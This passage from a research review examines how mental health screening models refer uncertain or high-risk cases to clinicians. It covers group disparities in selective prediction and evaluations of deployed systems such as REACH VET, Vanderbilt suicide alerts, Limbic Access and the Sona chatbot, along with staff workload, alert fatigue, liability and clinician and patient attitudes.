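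Hullman and colleagues mention two ways to correct for a change in population. One gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new ones, which requires knowing how the population has changed. The other adjusts the threshold based on whether recent sets contained the true answer. This second method could backfire in a service that learns the diagnosis only for referred patients. If every referred patient has a set with both answers, those sets always contain the true one, so no errors would be recorded, and the method would narrow its sets and refer fewer people.

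One test of referral in a new clinic had encouraging results, though it was in neurology. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used notes on children with epilepsy at two Ugandan referral centres. A language model proposed drug treatments. A program then compared these with the doctors' prescriptions and wrote instructions for the model based on its recurring mistakes. The researchers used 50 patients from the first centre for this training, and another 20 from the same centre to decide how much weight to give each of five versions of the instructions. The system's confidence in a treatment was high when the versions with the most weight ranked it first.

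| Result | First centre | Second centre |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the doctor, all visits | 70% | 75% |
| Visits retained at a confidence of 90% or more | 33% | 40% |
| Agreement on those visits | 94% | 96% |
| Agreement on the most confident half | 90% | 95% |

The same threshold worked at least as well at the second centre and led to slightly fewer referrals. Two conventional models trained at the first centre did much worse at the second. When the doctor prescribed a single drug at a first visit, the models' three suggestions included that drug about 70% of the time at the first centre but only about 40% at the second. A service that switched to one of these models could not assume its referral rule would still work.

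But the two centres were quite similar. Both were in Uganda and had specialist staff, and the second was easier for the language model. An answer counted as correct if it matched the doctor's choice, which may have depended on which drugs were available or affordable. In the half of visits at the second centre where the model was most confident, its answer still differed from the doctor's in 50 per 1,000. Rajesh and colleagues caution that a clinic would have to choose its threshold before using the model and keep checking it as its patients change.

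Most available tests in mental health evaluate prediction rather than referral. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* moved models between primary care and mental health care, and got the best results when training and testing were both in mental health care. The time period made less difference in *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients With Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Who Received Opioids*, where the model's ranking score with three months of follow-up was 0.85 for both the 2016–18 and the 2019–21 patients. But a ranking score does not show whether the predicted probabilities drifted between the two periods.

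### Unequal referral

Referral can also fail one group of patients even when the overall results look good. *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* reports a model that underestimated risk for women and Black patients and overestimated it for men and Asian patients. Suppose a service refers everyone with a predicted probability between 5% and 50%. If the model gives 4% to women whose true risk is 8%, the service does not refer them, even though 80 of every 1,000 have depression. If it gives 8% to men whose true risk is 4%, they all join the waiting list, although 96% are not depressed.

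Referring a group too often also does harm. Suppose the wait for an interview is eight weeks, and the service refers 30% of one group and 15% of another. The average wait per person screened is then 2.4 weeks in the first group and 1.2 in the second. The wait can delay treatment for patients whom the model would have correctly identified as depressed.

The cancer model ranked patients by risk more accurately among Black patients than in any other group, with a score of 0.92 compared with 0.74 for White patients, but it underestimated Black patients' risk. A rule with fixed limits would therefore refer too few of them.

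Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested how referral affects groups that a model already serves badly. They used two datasets of photographs, two of text and one of chest X-rays, none from mental health. They grouped the examples in each dataset by the correct answer and by a feature that could mislead the model. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on people with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. A depression model trained on health records could similarly learn to look for an antidepressant prescription and predict with high confidence that an untreated patient is well.

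Average accuracy rose with the referral rate in all five datasets, but the worst-served group did not always benefit. In a dataset of sentence pairs, referring half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as referral increased. In the X-ray data, it rose at some referral rates and fell at others.

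This is because a model gets roughly half of its least certain cases right. The table shows the effect of referring 20 such cases from each of two groups of 100 patients.

| | Group with 80% accuracy | Group with 40% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before referral | 80 right, 20 wrong | 40 right, 60 wrong |
| Referred | 10 right, 10 wrong | 10 right, 10 wrong |
| Retained | 70 right, 10 wrong | 30 right, 50 wrong |
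| Accuracy on retained cases | 87.5% | 37.5% |

Jones and colleagues prove this more generally for confidence that has a symmetric distribution of a common type, such as the bell curve. Referring more cases then steadily raises the AI's accuracy on a group's remaining cases if that accuracy starts above 50%, and lowers it if it starts below.

Few screening models are wrong about most members of an ethnic group, but many miss a large share of people who are ill. Among ill people, accuracy is the same as sensitivity. The two-stage glaucoma model described earlier had a sensitivity of 44% before any referral, so even a fair confidence threshold could have lowered its sensitivity on retained cases.

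Referral can reduce the number of wrong automatic predictions even when accuracy on retained cases falls. In the table, wrong automatic predictions in the worse-served group fall from 60 to 50, and clinicians may correct the 10 referred to them. Errors fall by half in the better-served group, which is a larger proportional reduction. The danger is that a service sees average accuracy rise and stops checking retained cases.

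### Suicide prediction by ethnic group

Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide*, used records of 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits to develop and test two models that predict suicide within 90 days. Both models were accurate for White, Hispanic and Asian patients but less accurate for Black patients, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and patients whose race or ethnicity was not recorded. Coley and colleagues concluded that the models might benefit these last groups less and harm them more.

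One explanation, which Psychiatric News (2021) reports, is that health records contain less about people who have had less access to care. Like the patient with the nearly empty record in an earlier example, they may get confident low scores, and then neither a risk rule nor an uncertainty rule would send them to a clinician. Another explanation, which Coley gave in a statement from the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2021), is that training maximizes accuracy over the whole population, so the model works best for the largest group. Some groups are also barely present in the data used to test models. According to *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, the researchers who validated one existing model on 77,973 patients reported no American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

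Other studies found smaller differences or none. The model for emergency visits performed similarly across racial and ethnic groups, and the model for patients with post-traumatic stress disorder had similar error rates for Black and White patients. *Maltreatment-Exposure Screening and Adolescent Mental Health* reports mixed results. One measure of maltreatment identified current mental health problems at age 12 much better in White adolescents than in Black adolescents (0.84 against 0.67), but its prediction of later problems did not differ significantly between the two groups.

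In the study that moved models between settings, sensitivity for Black patients was zero in some tests. But the primary care data included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, and the mental health data included twelve. With so few cases, a study can't establish or rule out a difference between groups. A service would have to test its model on its own patients.

Such a test should count missed cases. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions from emergency department*, a study outside mental health, found higher accuracy for Black patients than for White patients (79% against 75%) but lower sensitivity (54% against 65%). The model was more often right about Black patients who went home, but it missed a larger share of those who were admitted.

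### Remedies and what they cost

A service can set a separate referral threshold for each group. If the cancer model estimates women's risk at half its true value, lowering their threshold from 5% to 2.5% would refer the right women. The service would then need to record each patient's group, treat people with the same score differently, and have enough data to set each threshold. Dividing 5,000 calibration patients by two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands gives 40 groups with an average of 125 people. As discussed earlier, conformal prediction needs at least about 150 for a reliable 10% error level.

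Rare outcomes require far more data. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* gives a rate of 0.023% for suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. At that rate, a group that made 1% of 14 million visits would have about 32 suicides, too few to set thresholds by age and sex within the group.

Giving the model each patient's race is simpler but may not help. It improved neither ranking nor calibration in the cancer study, and in the hospital admissions study it lowered sensitivity for Black patients from 54% to 43%. Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that minimizes error in whichever group has the highest error. Accuracy became more similar across groups, and referral then improved accuracy in every group. The method needs group labels during training but not when the service uses the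 model.

Recalibration on local patients can correct a model's probabilities when it is used in a new population, such as the 5% that should have been 17%. It requires confirmed diagnoses for a representative sample, and a single correction for all patients can leave errors within groups. In the intensive care study, temperature scaling left MedFuse's ranking score on retained patients at 0.71. Training that gave more weight to people with rare conditions raised the score to 0.76, but the overall calibration error rose from 2 to 5 points, and the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant.

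To find out whether any of these remedies has worked, a service needs to know how many retained patients are ill, which it can estimate by interviewing a random sample of them. Suppose it retains 10,000 people a year and interviews 300, which takes clinicians 300 hours at an hour each. If they find six missed cases, the estimated rate is 20 per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 43. That is about 70 to 430 missed cases among all 10,000 people. If they find none, the service can be about 95% sure that the rate is below 10 per 1,000.

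Checking groups separately multiplies the number of interviews needed. If the 300 people include only 30 from a small ethnic group and none of the 30 is ill, the true rate in that group could still be almost 100 per 1,000. Interviewing 300 people from each of five groups would take 1,500 hours.

The audit also depends on the interviewers. A clinician who knows that the model gave a confident "no" may look less carefully, so the service should mix these patients with ordinary referrals and hide the model's output. Even so, the pilot may give the clinician the same answers he gave on the questionnaire. For suicide, an interview cannot establish the outcome. At 0.3 deaths per 1,000 visits, a random sample of 300 would probably contain none. A service would have to link all its retained cases to later hospital and death records and wait months for the results.

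## Referral in services that use prediction models

Services already use prediction models with real patients, mostly to find people in danger. The table shows what each of five systems does.

| System | What brings in a clinician | What ambiguity leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis model, Birmingham | One of the 25 highest risk scores | Nothing |
| Suicide alerts, Tennessee neurology clinics | Predicted risk of at least 2% | Nothing |
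| REACH VET, US veterans' hospitals | Top 0.1% of risk scores | Nothing |
| Limbic Access, English talking therapies | Every patient has an assessment; acute risk triggers an immediate alert | Extra questionnaires |
| Sona, a wellness chatbot | Signs of suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire or conversation | A direct question about safety |

None of the evaluations of these systems tested whether sending uncertain predictions to a clinician makes care safer. If a system responds to ambiguity at all, it asks the patient another question rather than offering an appointment. The evaluations are still relevant to referral, because a clinician has to notice the case, reach the patient and have time to help, whatever triggers the referral.

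### A fortnightly list of patients near crisis

*Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on the records of 17,122 patients of a mental health trust in Birmingham and Solihull. Each week, the model estimated every patient's risk of a crisis, such as an emergency assessment or a hospital admission, in the next 28 days. At a threshold with 85% specificity, it predicted 58% of the crises. Because the base rate was about 4%, a crisis would follow only about 14% of the alarms.

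Every two weeks from November 2018 to May 2019, four community teams with 60 clinicians received a list of the 25 patients with the highest scores. As with any fixed quota, a patient could drop off the list just because others had got worse.

The clinicians completed 935 first reviews. In 81% of these, they said they were already managing the risk or had been in contact with the patient within the past week. They planned to telephone the patient in 5% of cases and to meet in person in 8%, so the list prompted plans for new contact with about one patient in eight.

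The teams disagreed with only 7% of the predictions, but this figure probably understates their doubts. Disagreement was one of five answers to a question about what the clinician would do next, and the totals suggest that clinicians chose only one. A clinician who had phoned the patient the day before would probably have chosen the answer that covered the call, whatever they thought of the score. When asked for their own view, clinicians rated 38% of these patients as low risk. These ratings don't necessarily contradict the model, since even the highest-ranked patients may be unlikely to have a crisis within a month.

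Garriga and colleagues also report that the predictions were useful in 64% of cases. That figure appears to be a share of answers, and clinicians could give more than one answer per patient. On 340 of the 856 follow-up forms (40%), they answered that the prediction was not useful. One team gave that answer for about seven in ten patients, and the researchers could not explain why.

Clinicians said the list helped them try to prevent a crisis in about a fifth of cases, but the study had no comparison group, so it is unknown whether the list prevented any. The researchers point out that asking clinicians to ignore the warnings would have been unethical. However, they could have introduced the list in some teams before others and compared the number of crises.

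A rule based on uncertainty might have selected different patients. The model's ranking score was 0.80 overall but only 0.62 for patients with no new information in their records for a year or more. The model also tended to give patients lower scores when they had no events such as hospital admissions. The list could therefore leave out someone who had lost touch with the service, like the earlier patient with the nearly empty record.

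### Alerts that interrupt an appointment

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The clinics did not screen every patient for suicide risk. When a patient checked in, a model used health records to predict the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. It estimated a risk of 2% or more at 596 of 7,732 appointments.

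At about half of these appointments, chosen at random, an alert window opened on the clinician's screen. At the others, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the clinician had to point at them to see the full alert. The researchers also checked records from a year earlier for patients at the same clinics with similar predicted risk.

| | Interrupting alert | Passive alert | Year before, no alert |
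|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 42% | 4% | not recorded |
| Notes contain an assessment | 22% | 4% | 8% |

The passive alert did no better than having no alert. If a service only displays a model's uncertainty beside a patient's name and leaves the rest to the clinician, the display may likewise change nothing, even when it is accurate.

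The trial cannot show whether the interrupting alert prevented harm, and its results suggest that the model overestimated risk. The average predicted probability was a little over 3%. At that rate, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide within 30 days, but the researchers found no attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in the records. Some patients may have gone to other hospitals, and some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but that is unlikely to account for all 19. With better calibrated probabilities, far fewer patients would have reached the 2% threshold.

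### The veterans' programme

The US Veterans Health Administration introduced REACH VET nationally in 2017. Every month, a model ranks the patients at each facility by suicide risk, and clinicians review the care of those in the top 0.1% and try to contact them. According to GovExec (2025), an official told Congress that the programme had identified more than 130,000 veterans.

*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) covers the programme's first two years. Clinicians tried to contact 43% of the veterans identified in March 2017 and 86% in December 2018. About seven in ten attempts succeeded, so by the end clinicians were reaching 61% of the veterans identified.

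The programme's effect is hard to measure because patients often enter the top 0.1% after a bad period, and many would improve without it. The evaluation therefore compared these patients with those in the next 0.2%, who were not in the programme, and made the same comparison for the years before the programme existed. The table shows how the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt changed from the six months before identification to the six months after.

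| Period | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

The additional drop during the programme was 2 percentage points, or 5 points after McCarthy and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The adjustment made a surprisingly large difference, given that average age and the share of men differed little between the two periods, so the smaller estimate may be safer to use. The programme was also associated with more new safety plans, which set out what a patient will do in a crisis, and with slightly fewer psychiatric admissions.

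REACH VET has so far shown no sign of reducing deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, used the same kind of comparison with data up to 2021. After 24 months, the suicide rate among identified veterans was 0.92 times the rate expected from the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). This is compatible with anything from about a third fewer suicides to about a quarter more. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients.

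Even a very effective programme of this kind could prevent only a small share of suicides among the health service's patients. In an early version of the model, the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk died by suicide at 30 times the average rate, so they accounted for about 3% of the deaths. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* similarly reports that the model missed 98.1% of suicides. Lowering the threshold would include more of the patients who go on to die by suicide, but clinicians would have to contact many more patients for each death they might prevent.

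The Veterans Health Administration has since replaced the model with a second version, which still selects patients by risk. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes this version as developed with data on more than 7 million veterans. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that it no longer uses race or ethnicity, and that it adds military sexual trauma and violence by a partner as risk factors after criticism that the programme overlooked women.

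### A chatbot at the entrance to talking therapies

Limbic Access comes closest to using uncertainty. People in England use this chatbot on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies services to refer themselves for treatment of depression and anxiety. Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, explain that the chatbot estimates a patient's most likely problem during the conversation. If the most likely problem is unclear, it adds questionnaires on specific disorders, such as panic disorder or social anxiety. A patient who reports acute danger gets directions to emergency services, and the service receives a crisis alert.

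A clinician then assesses the patient in any case, so this is a form of open advice. The clinician receives a report with the level of risk, the questionnaire scores and the model's predicted main and secondary problems. Mircea and colleagues do not mention a measure of confidence in those predictions. If the model still cannot clearly distinguish between two disorders after the extra questionnaires, the clinician may see one listed first without knowing how close the result was.

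*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) compared 21,568 patients who used the chatbot with 43,294 who came to the same nine services by other routes, such as a telephone call or a family doctor.

| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
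| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Changed level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered | 58% | 27.4% |

The shorter assessments are believable, since clinicians had the questionnaire scores in advance. They were also shorter partly because the services used the scores to book shorter appointments for simpler cases.

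The difference in recovery is harder to attribute to the chatbot. Patients chose their own route, and those who used the chatbot had slightly milder problems. Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for severity only by using the level of treatment each patient received. About 3% of chatbot users skipped the clinical questions, so their clinicians got little more information than usual. Yet 46.9% of these patients who finished treatment recovered, compared with 27.4% of patients from other routes. Most of the gap therefore remains without the information that is supposed to explain it. There were only about 150 such patients, but the result suggests that people who use a chatbot differ from those who don't in ways the study could not measure. Several of the researchers work for Limbic, which sells the chatbot.

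Clinicians say they like having the reports. Mircea and colleagues, most of whom also work for Limbic, surveyed 131 clinicians, who rated their wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 6 at 4.7 in assessments with a report and 3.8 in those without. They also found it easier to prepare for assessments and finish them on time when they had a report. The survey did not check whether the clinicians' conclusions were correct, so it doesn't measure how often wrong suggestions misled them.

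### Handing a chatbot user to a person

Many people now discuss their mental health with chatbots with no clinician involved. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) reviewed 27 studies, 21 of which reported inadequate detection of crises, though this count does not show how often chatbots fail. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), only three of seven chatbots gave a user in crisis a specific number to call, and two of those did so two messages after the user mentioned suicidal thoughts. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* (2025) also found that chatbots rarely gave crisis contacts unless the user asked, although Snapchat's chatbot recognized every case that needed more support. Newer models may do better.

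Even if a chatbot always displays the right crisis line number, the user still has to call it. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) discusses an alternative, the "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a crisis counsellor. It describes research into whether this improves outcomes as a priority.

For *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) recruited American adults through online research platforms to use Sona, a wellness chatbot. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, whose last question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Any answer other than "not at all" sent an alert to a team of clinicians, who phoned the participant.

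A second phase had different participants, all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. In this phase, a language model also read each conversation after it ended and sent an alert if it found signs of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm. Clinicians could now send text messages as well.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People with an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
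| Average time until a clinician tried to make contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The technology and the staff both responded quickly, but most of the people staff tried to reach did not answer. The only participant the team later assessed as being in acute danger triggered an alert at the start of the second phase and did not respond to calls, emails or texts. Thirty days later, the questionnaire triggered another alert. This time the participant replied by text and described current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The clinician contacted the county crisis service, and police visited.

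People who could not be reached often went back to the chatbot. In the first phase, 48 of the 56 had at least one more conversation with it, and together they had 444. A service that counts these people as referred would wrongly assume that a clinician is looking after them.

Glasner and colleagues also tested the detection model on conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. It flagged all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of the 309 with no warning signs. But the comparison left out conversations with some warning signs and no confirmed crisis, where a model is most likely to be uncertain.

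The participants had joined a paid study and were not necessarily looking for help, so a clinic might reach more of its patients. Several of the seven people interviewed afterwards appreciated the call, but it surprised even people who remembered reading that it might happen. All three researchers are affiliated with the company behind the study.

### Staff time and waiting lists

Suppose a service screens 1,000 people a week and refers 15% of them, and each review takes 30 minutes. The 150 reviews take 75 clinician hours, or the full working week of two people. The total would be 136 hours if each review took 54 minutes, like an ordinary assessment in the Limbic study, and 104 hours if each took 42 minutes, the average with a chatbot report.

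These figures exclude the time staff spend trying to reach people and are calculated as if everyone attends. If the service reached only 42% of the people it referred, as in the second Sona phase, clinicians would review 63 of the 150.

A small shortage of staff soon produces a long wait. If clinicians have 60 hours a week instead of 75, they can see only 120 people, and the queue grows by 30 every week. After six months, 780 people are waiting, and a new patient waits six and a half weeks. The service could stop the growth by referring 12% instead of 15%, but then 30 more people a week would get an automatic answer based on an uncertain prediction.

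Long waits are already a serious problem in England's talking therapies. Rollwage and colleagues cite figures for 2021–22 in which 31% of referrals left the waiting list before treatment began. Patients in their own study waited about two weeks for an assessment but more than ten for treatment, so most of the delay came after the assessment. Reviewing uncertain cases quickly would settle the diagnosis sooner but would do little to shorten the wait for treatment.

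### Alert fatigue and loss of skill

Clinicians who see many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts without reading them. Walsh and colleagues consider this problem, known as alert fatigue, the main drawback of interrupting alerts, but their trial was too small to detect it. Its 71 clinicians saw 289 interrupting alerts in six months, an average of four each. A clinician in a busy screening service could see that many in a morning, and the trial's 42% response rate might not last there.

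In REACH VET, the share of cases that clinicians acknowledged rose from 51% to 91% between March 2017 and December 2018, which is some evidence against a decline. However, senior managers received monthly figures for each facility, so clinicians had a reason to complete the task whether or not they found it useful. An acknowledgment also doesn't show how carefully someone reviewed the case.

Fatigue could be worse when uncertainty triggers the referral. A clinician can check whether a patient flagged for suicide risk has suicidal thoughts, but may have nothing specific to look for if told only that the model was unsure.

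Clinicians might also gradually lose skill, which none of these evaluations measured. In the Limbic survey, about nine in ten of the clinicians had been in their jobs for less than five years, and most received a report for the majority of their assessments. The researchers had to exclude eight others because every assessment they had done in the past month came with a report. People who learn to assess patients with a report that already gives the likely diagnosis get less practice at working it out, and might struggle when the model is uncertain or unavailable. But the questionnaire scores might teach them to notice symptoms they would have overlooked. Testing them from time to time on cases without a report would show which effect is stronger.

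Split decisions would also leave clinicians seeing mostly ambiguous patients and few typical ones, which could distort their sense of how common or severe a disorder usually is.

### Who is responsible

A referral creates a record that a clinician was warned. In the Vanderbilt trial, clinicians responded to 121 interrupting alerts by choosing to assess the patient's suicide risk, but the notes contained an assessment in only 63 of those cases. In the other 58, the records showed a decision to assess the patient but no assessment. If one of those patients had died, the clinician would have been in a worse legal position than if there had been no alert. The researchers consulted the hospital's lawyers about this liability before the trial began.

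The Sona team dealt with part of this problem by making one person responsible for each alert. The first clinician to respond posted an eyes emoji so colleagues knew someone had taken the case, and the system kept sending reminders until that person recorded an outcome. All 365 alerts had a documented outcome. But the clinicians worked only on weekdays, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend.

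*AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of a neighbouring field, found that sources often call for a hand-over to a person, but that none of them set out a testable procedure for it, with a trigger, a time limit and a plan for when nobody answers.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, stay alert to automation bias and override an output. It does not set a referral threshold or a deadline for reviewing a case. The EU has since postponed the date its rules for high-risk systems take effect.

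In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the recommendation itself. Software that gives clinicians advice and shows the basis for it can meet this condition, but a model that decides cases without referring them to a clinician could not. An Illinois law of 2025 goes further and forbids licensed professionals to let AI make therapeutic decisions independently. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a notice that refers them to a crisis service. A chatbot can give this notice by displaying a telephone number, without anyone checking whether the user calls.

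## What clinicians and patients say about uncertain predictions

Referral works only if clinicians are willing to use the model's output and patients are willing to see the clinician. Interviews and surveys can show what both groups would accept and how they expect to behave, but not whether referral improves decisions, because participants are judging invented cases or general statements about AI.

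### Five psychologists and an uncertain model

The most detailed evidence comes from the Danish online treatment service. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants there. In sessions of up to an hour, each thought aloud while using a prototype on four invented patients.

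The service offers four treatments, for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia, and the model estimates which suits an applicant best. It makes 100 predictions for each applicant using Monte Carlo dropout with a dropout rate of 5%. The screen shows the predictions as violin plots, one per treatment. A plot is more stretched when its predictions vary more. Charts underneath show which answers count for and against each treatment.

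The researchers defined "confidence" as the probability and "uncertainty" as the width of the spread. The psychologists often confused the two words but could still read the plots. One said a probability of 70% might be enough if uncertainty was low, and that the team should review any case where the shapes overlapped too much. Another looked for the roundest part of the shape and could not tell whether the shape counted as wide.

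That doubt is reasonable, because the width has no natural scale. Kelly and colleagues chose the 5% dropout rate when they designed the model, and a higher rate would generally have widened the shapes even if the patient's answers stayed the same. Overlap can mislead too. If all 100 predictions put depression near 48% and social phobia near 44%, the two shapes would be compact and separate, even though the model rates the two diagnoses almost equally likely.

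The display did help with one fictional patient, a man with a fear of heights. He had low scores on every questionnaire, and several psychologists overlooked that he had answered yes when asked if he had a phobia. They noticed only when the model recommended treatment for specific phobia and showed this answer as the main reason.

Another invented patient could have had either depression or social phobia as her main problem. One psychologist, who was undecided about her, adopted the model's prediction. A service would refer a case like this to get an independent opinion, which it doesn't get if the clinician adopts the model's answer. The psychologists had no figures on the model's accuracy. When Kelly and colleagues tested it on 267 patients, its prediction differed from the clinic's choice of treatment for 60 of them, and in 22 of those 60 cases it confused depression with social phobia.

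The psychologists trusted the model more as they used it, largely because it agreed with them. One of them pointed out that the model and the psychologists could both be wrong. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because the engineers trained the model to reproduce choices made by the clinic's psychologists. If those psychologists tend to overlook social phobia in depressed patients, the model will probably miss it too.

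Interviews with five clinicians cannot show how common an opinion is, though Kelly and colleagues may be right that five participants are usually enough to find most problems with an interface. Four of the five had already tried generative AI in their private lives, so they may have been more open to the model than other clinicians. Anthony Kelly, who led the work on the model, was also one of the two researchers who analyzed the interviews.

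### Sending people forward but never turning them away

The psychologists would trust the model to send clear cases straight to a clinical interview, but not to diagnose anyone or reject an applicant. They wanted to know that it took suicide risk into account, and they thought it should alert them when they shouldn't trust it. These conditions amount to selective prediction, with a separate process for escalating cases based on risk.

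This is a cautious version of split decisions, because a psychologist still interviews everyone the model sends forward. It can still do harm. One psychologist described applicants who open up for an hour and are then rejected for a reason they had already given in writing. It may not save time either. Suppose reading an application takes 10 minutes and an interview takes an hour. Skipping the reading saves time only if psychologists would have rejected fewer than one in six of the forwarded applicants after reading their applications.

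The prototype is not built for this task, because its four probabilities always add up to 100% and none of them stands for "unsuitable for this service". Someone whose depression is too severe for online treatment could get a very confident prediction of depression. The model also does not receive what applicants write in their own words, which all five psychologists considered a serious limitation. Its uncertainty therefore cannot reflect anything in that text. One psychologist said that some applications look like clear-cut depression from the scores but are clear rejections once someone reads the text.

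Kelly and colleagues suggest a simpler display, a traffic light based on conformal prediction that shows green for one possible answer, amber for several and red for none. This would be quicker to read than a violin plot, but psychologists might trust green too much, because the errors concentrate among predictions with a single answer.

In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026), an opinion article with no participants, Kelly proposed a fixed limit on uncertainty. Kelly argues that developers should make three testable promises: that the model's probabilities are reliable, that it works for every group it is meant for, and that it signals uncertainty when patients differ from those in the training data. If a promise is broken, the health service would investigate and might retrain or suspend the model.

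In Kelly's example, the Danish model abstains when its uncertainty is higher than for 95% of the patients used to validate it, and a psychologist reviews the case. The model would refer about 5% of applicants as long as they resemble the validation patients, and a higher share would be a sign that something had changed. But 5% of the 267 test patients is about 13. Even if the model had disagreed with the clinic about all 13, it would not have referred the other 47 of the 60 disagreements.

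Kelly proposes measuring uncertainty with the negative log-likelihood, which depends on the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A service does not know the correct answer for a new applicant, so it cannot use this measure to decide whom to refer. It could instead use predictive entropy, which the article also lists.

### Who should make the decision?

Other clinicians set similar conditions. *Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of people working in mental health care. These clinicians were more willing to accept AI if it supported their judgment, and more cautious if it acted independently or influenced high-risk decisions. Hospital staff are also more cautious when patients are at higher risk. According to *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 75% of 57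 acute-care clinicians would trust AI with stable patients on a ward, but only 44% with critically ill patients.

Hudson and colleagues grouped their findings under nine headings, including perceived risks, potential uses and effects on the therapeutic relationship. None is about how a model should report uncertainty or refer a case to a clinician. General support for "human oversight" does not show whether clinicians would rather see an uncertain prediction or have the system withhold it.

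Benda, Desai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 500 American adults online for *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*. The sample matched the population in age, race and gender, and 43% said they had been told at some point that they had a mental illness. They ran the survey in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed.

About 71% of respondents were comfortable with AI replacing a professional in recommending general wellness strategies, and 66% in recommending talk therapy. But only 25% were comfortable with AI telling someone that they have depression, and 21% that they have bipolar disorder.

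Benda and colleagues asked who is responsible when a professional and a computer program work together and make an error. Of the 500 respondents, 82% chose the professional and only 6% chose the company that made the program. They could select every answer that applied, but the counts add up to exactly 500, which suggests that each person gave only one. Some of those who chose the professional might also have blamed the company.

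Benda and colleagues conclude that patients want professionals to make the final decision. They infer this from answers about comfort and responsibility and from written comments, because they did not ask about it directly. The inference is plausible, but 53% of respondents said they would question a doctor's assessment if the doctor found no mental health problem and a program that is right about 80% of the time found one. Seventeen percent said the disagreement would not affect their trust. A clinician who overrules a model may therefore face a patient's doubts as well as blame for any mistake.

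Researchers have asked cancer patients more directly about dividing work between doctors and AI. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (2025) reviewed nine studies that compared care from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor using AI, and most patients preferred a doctor using AI. This supports open advice, where the doctor decides about everyone, but it doesn't show what patients would think of split decisions, where the AI would decide only the clear cases.

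### Would patients follow the recommendation?

A referral also requires the patient to agree to see someone. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, asked 1,185 American adults to imagine six medical recommendations, including one to have a psychiatric evaluation because of risk factors for depression. They randomly varied whether a recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor using a risk calculator or a doctor using AI.

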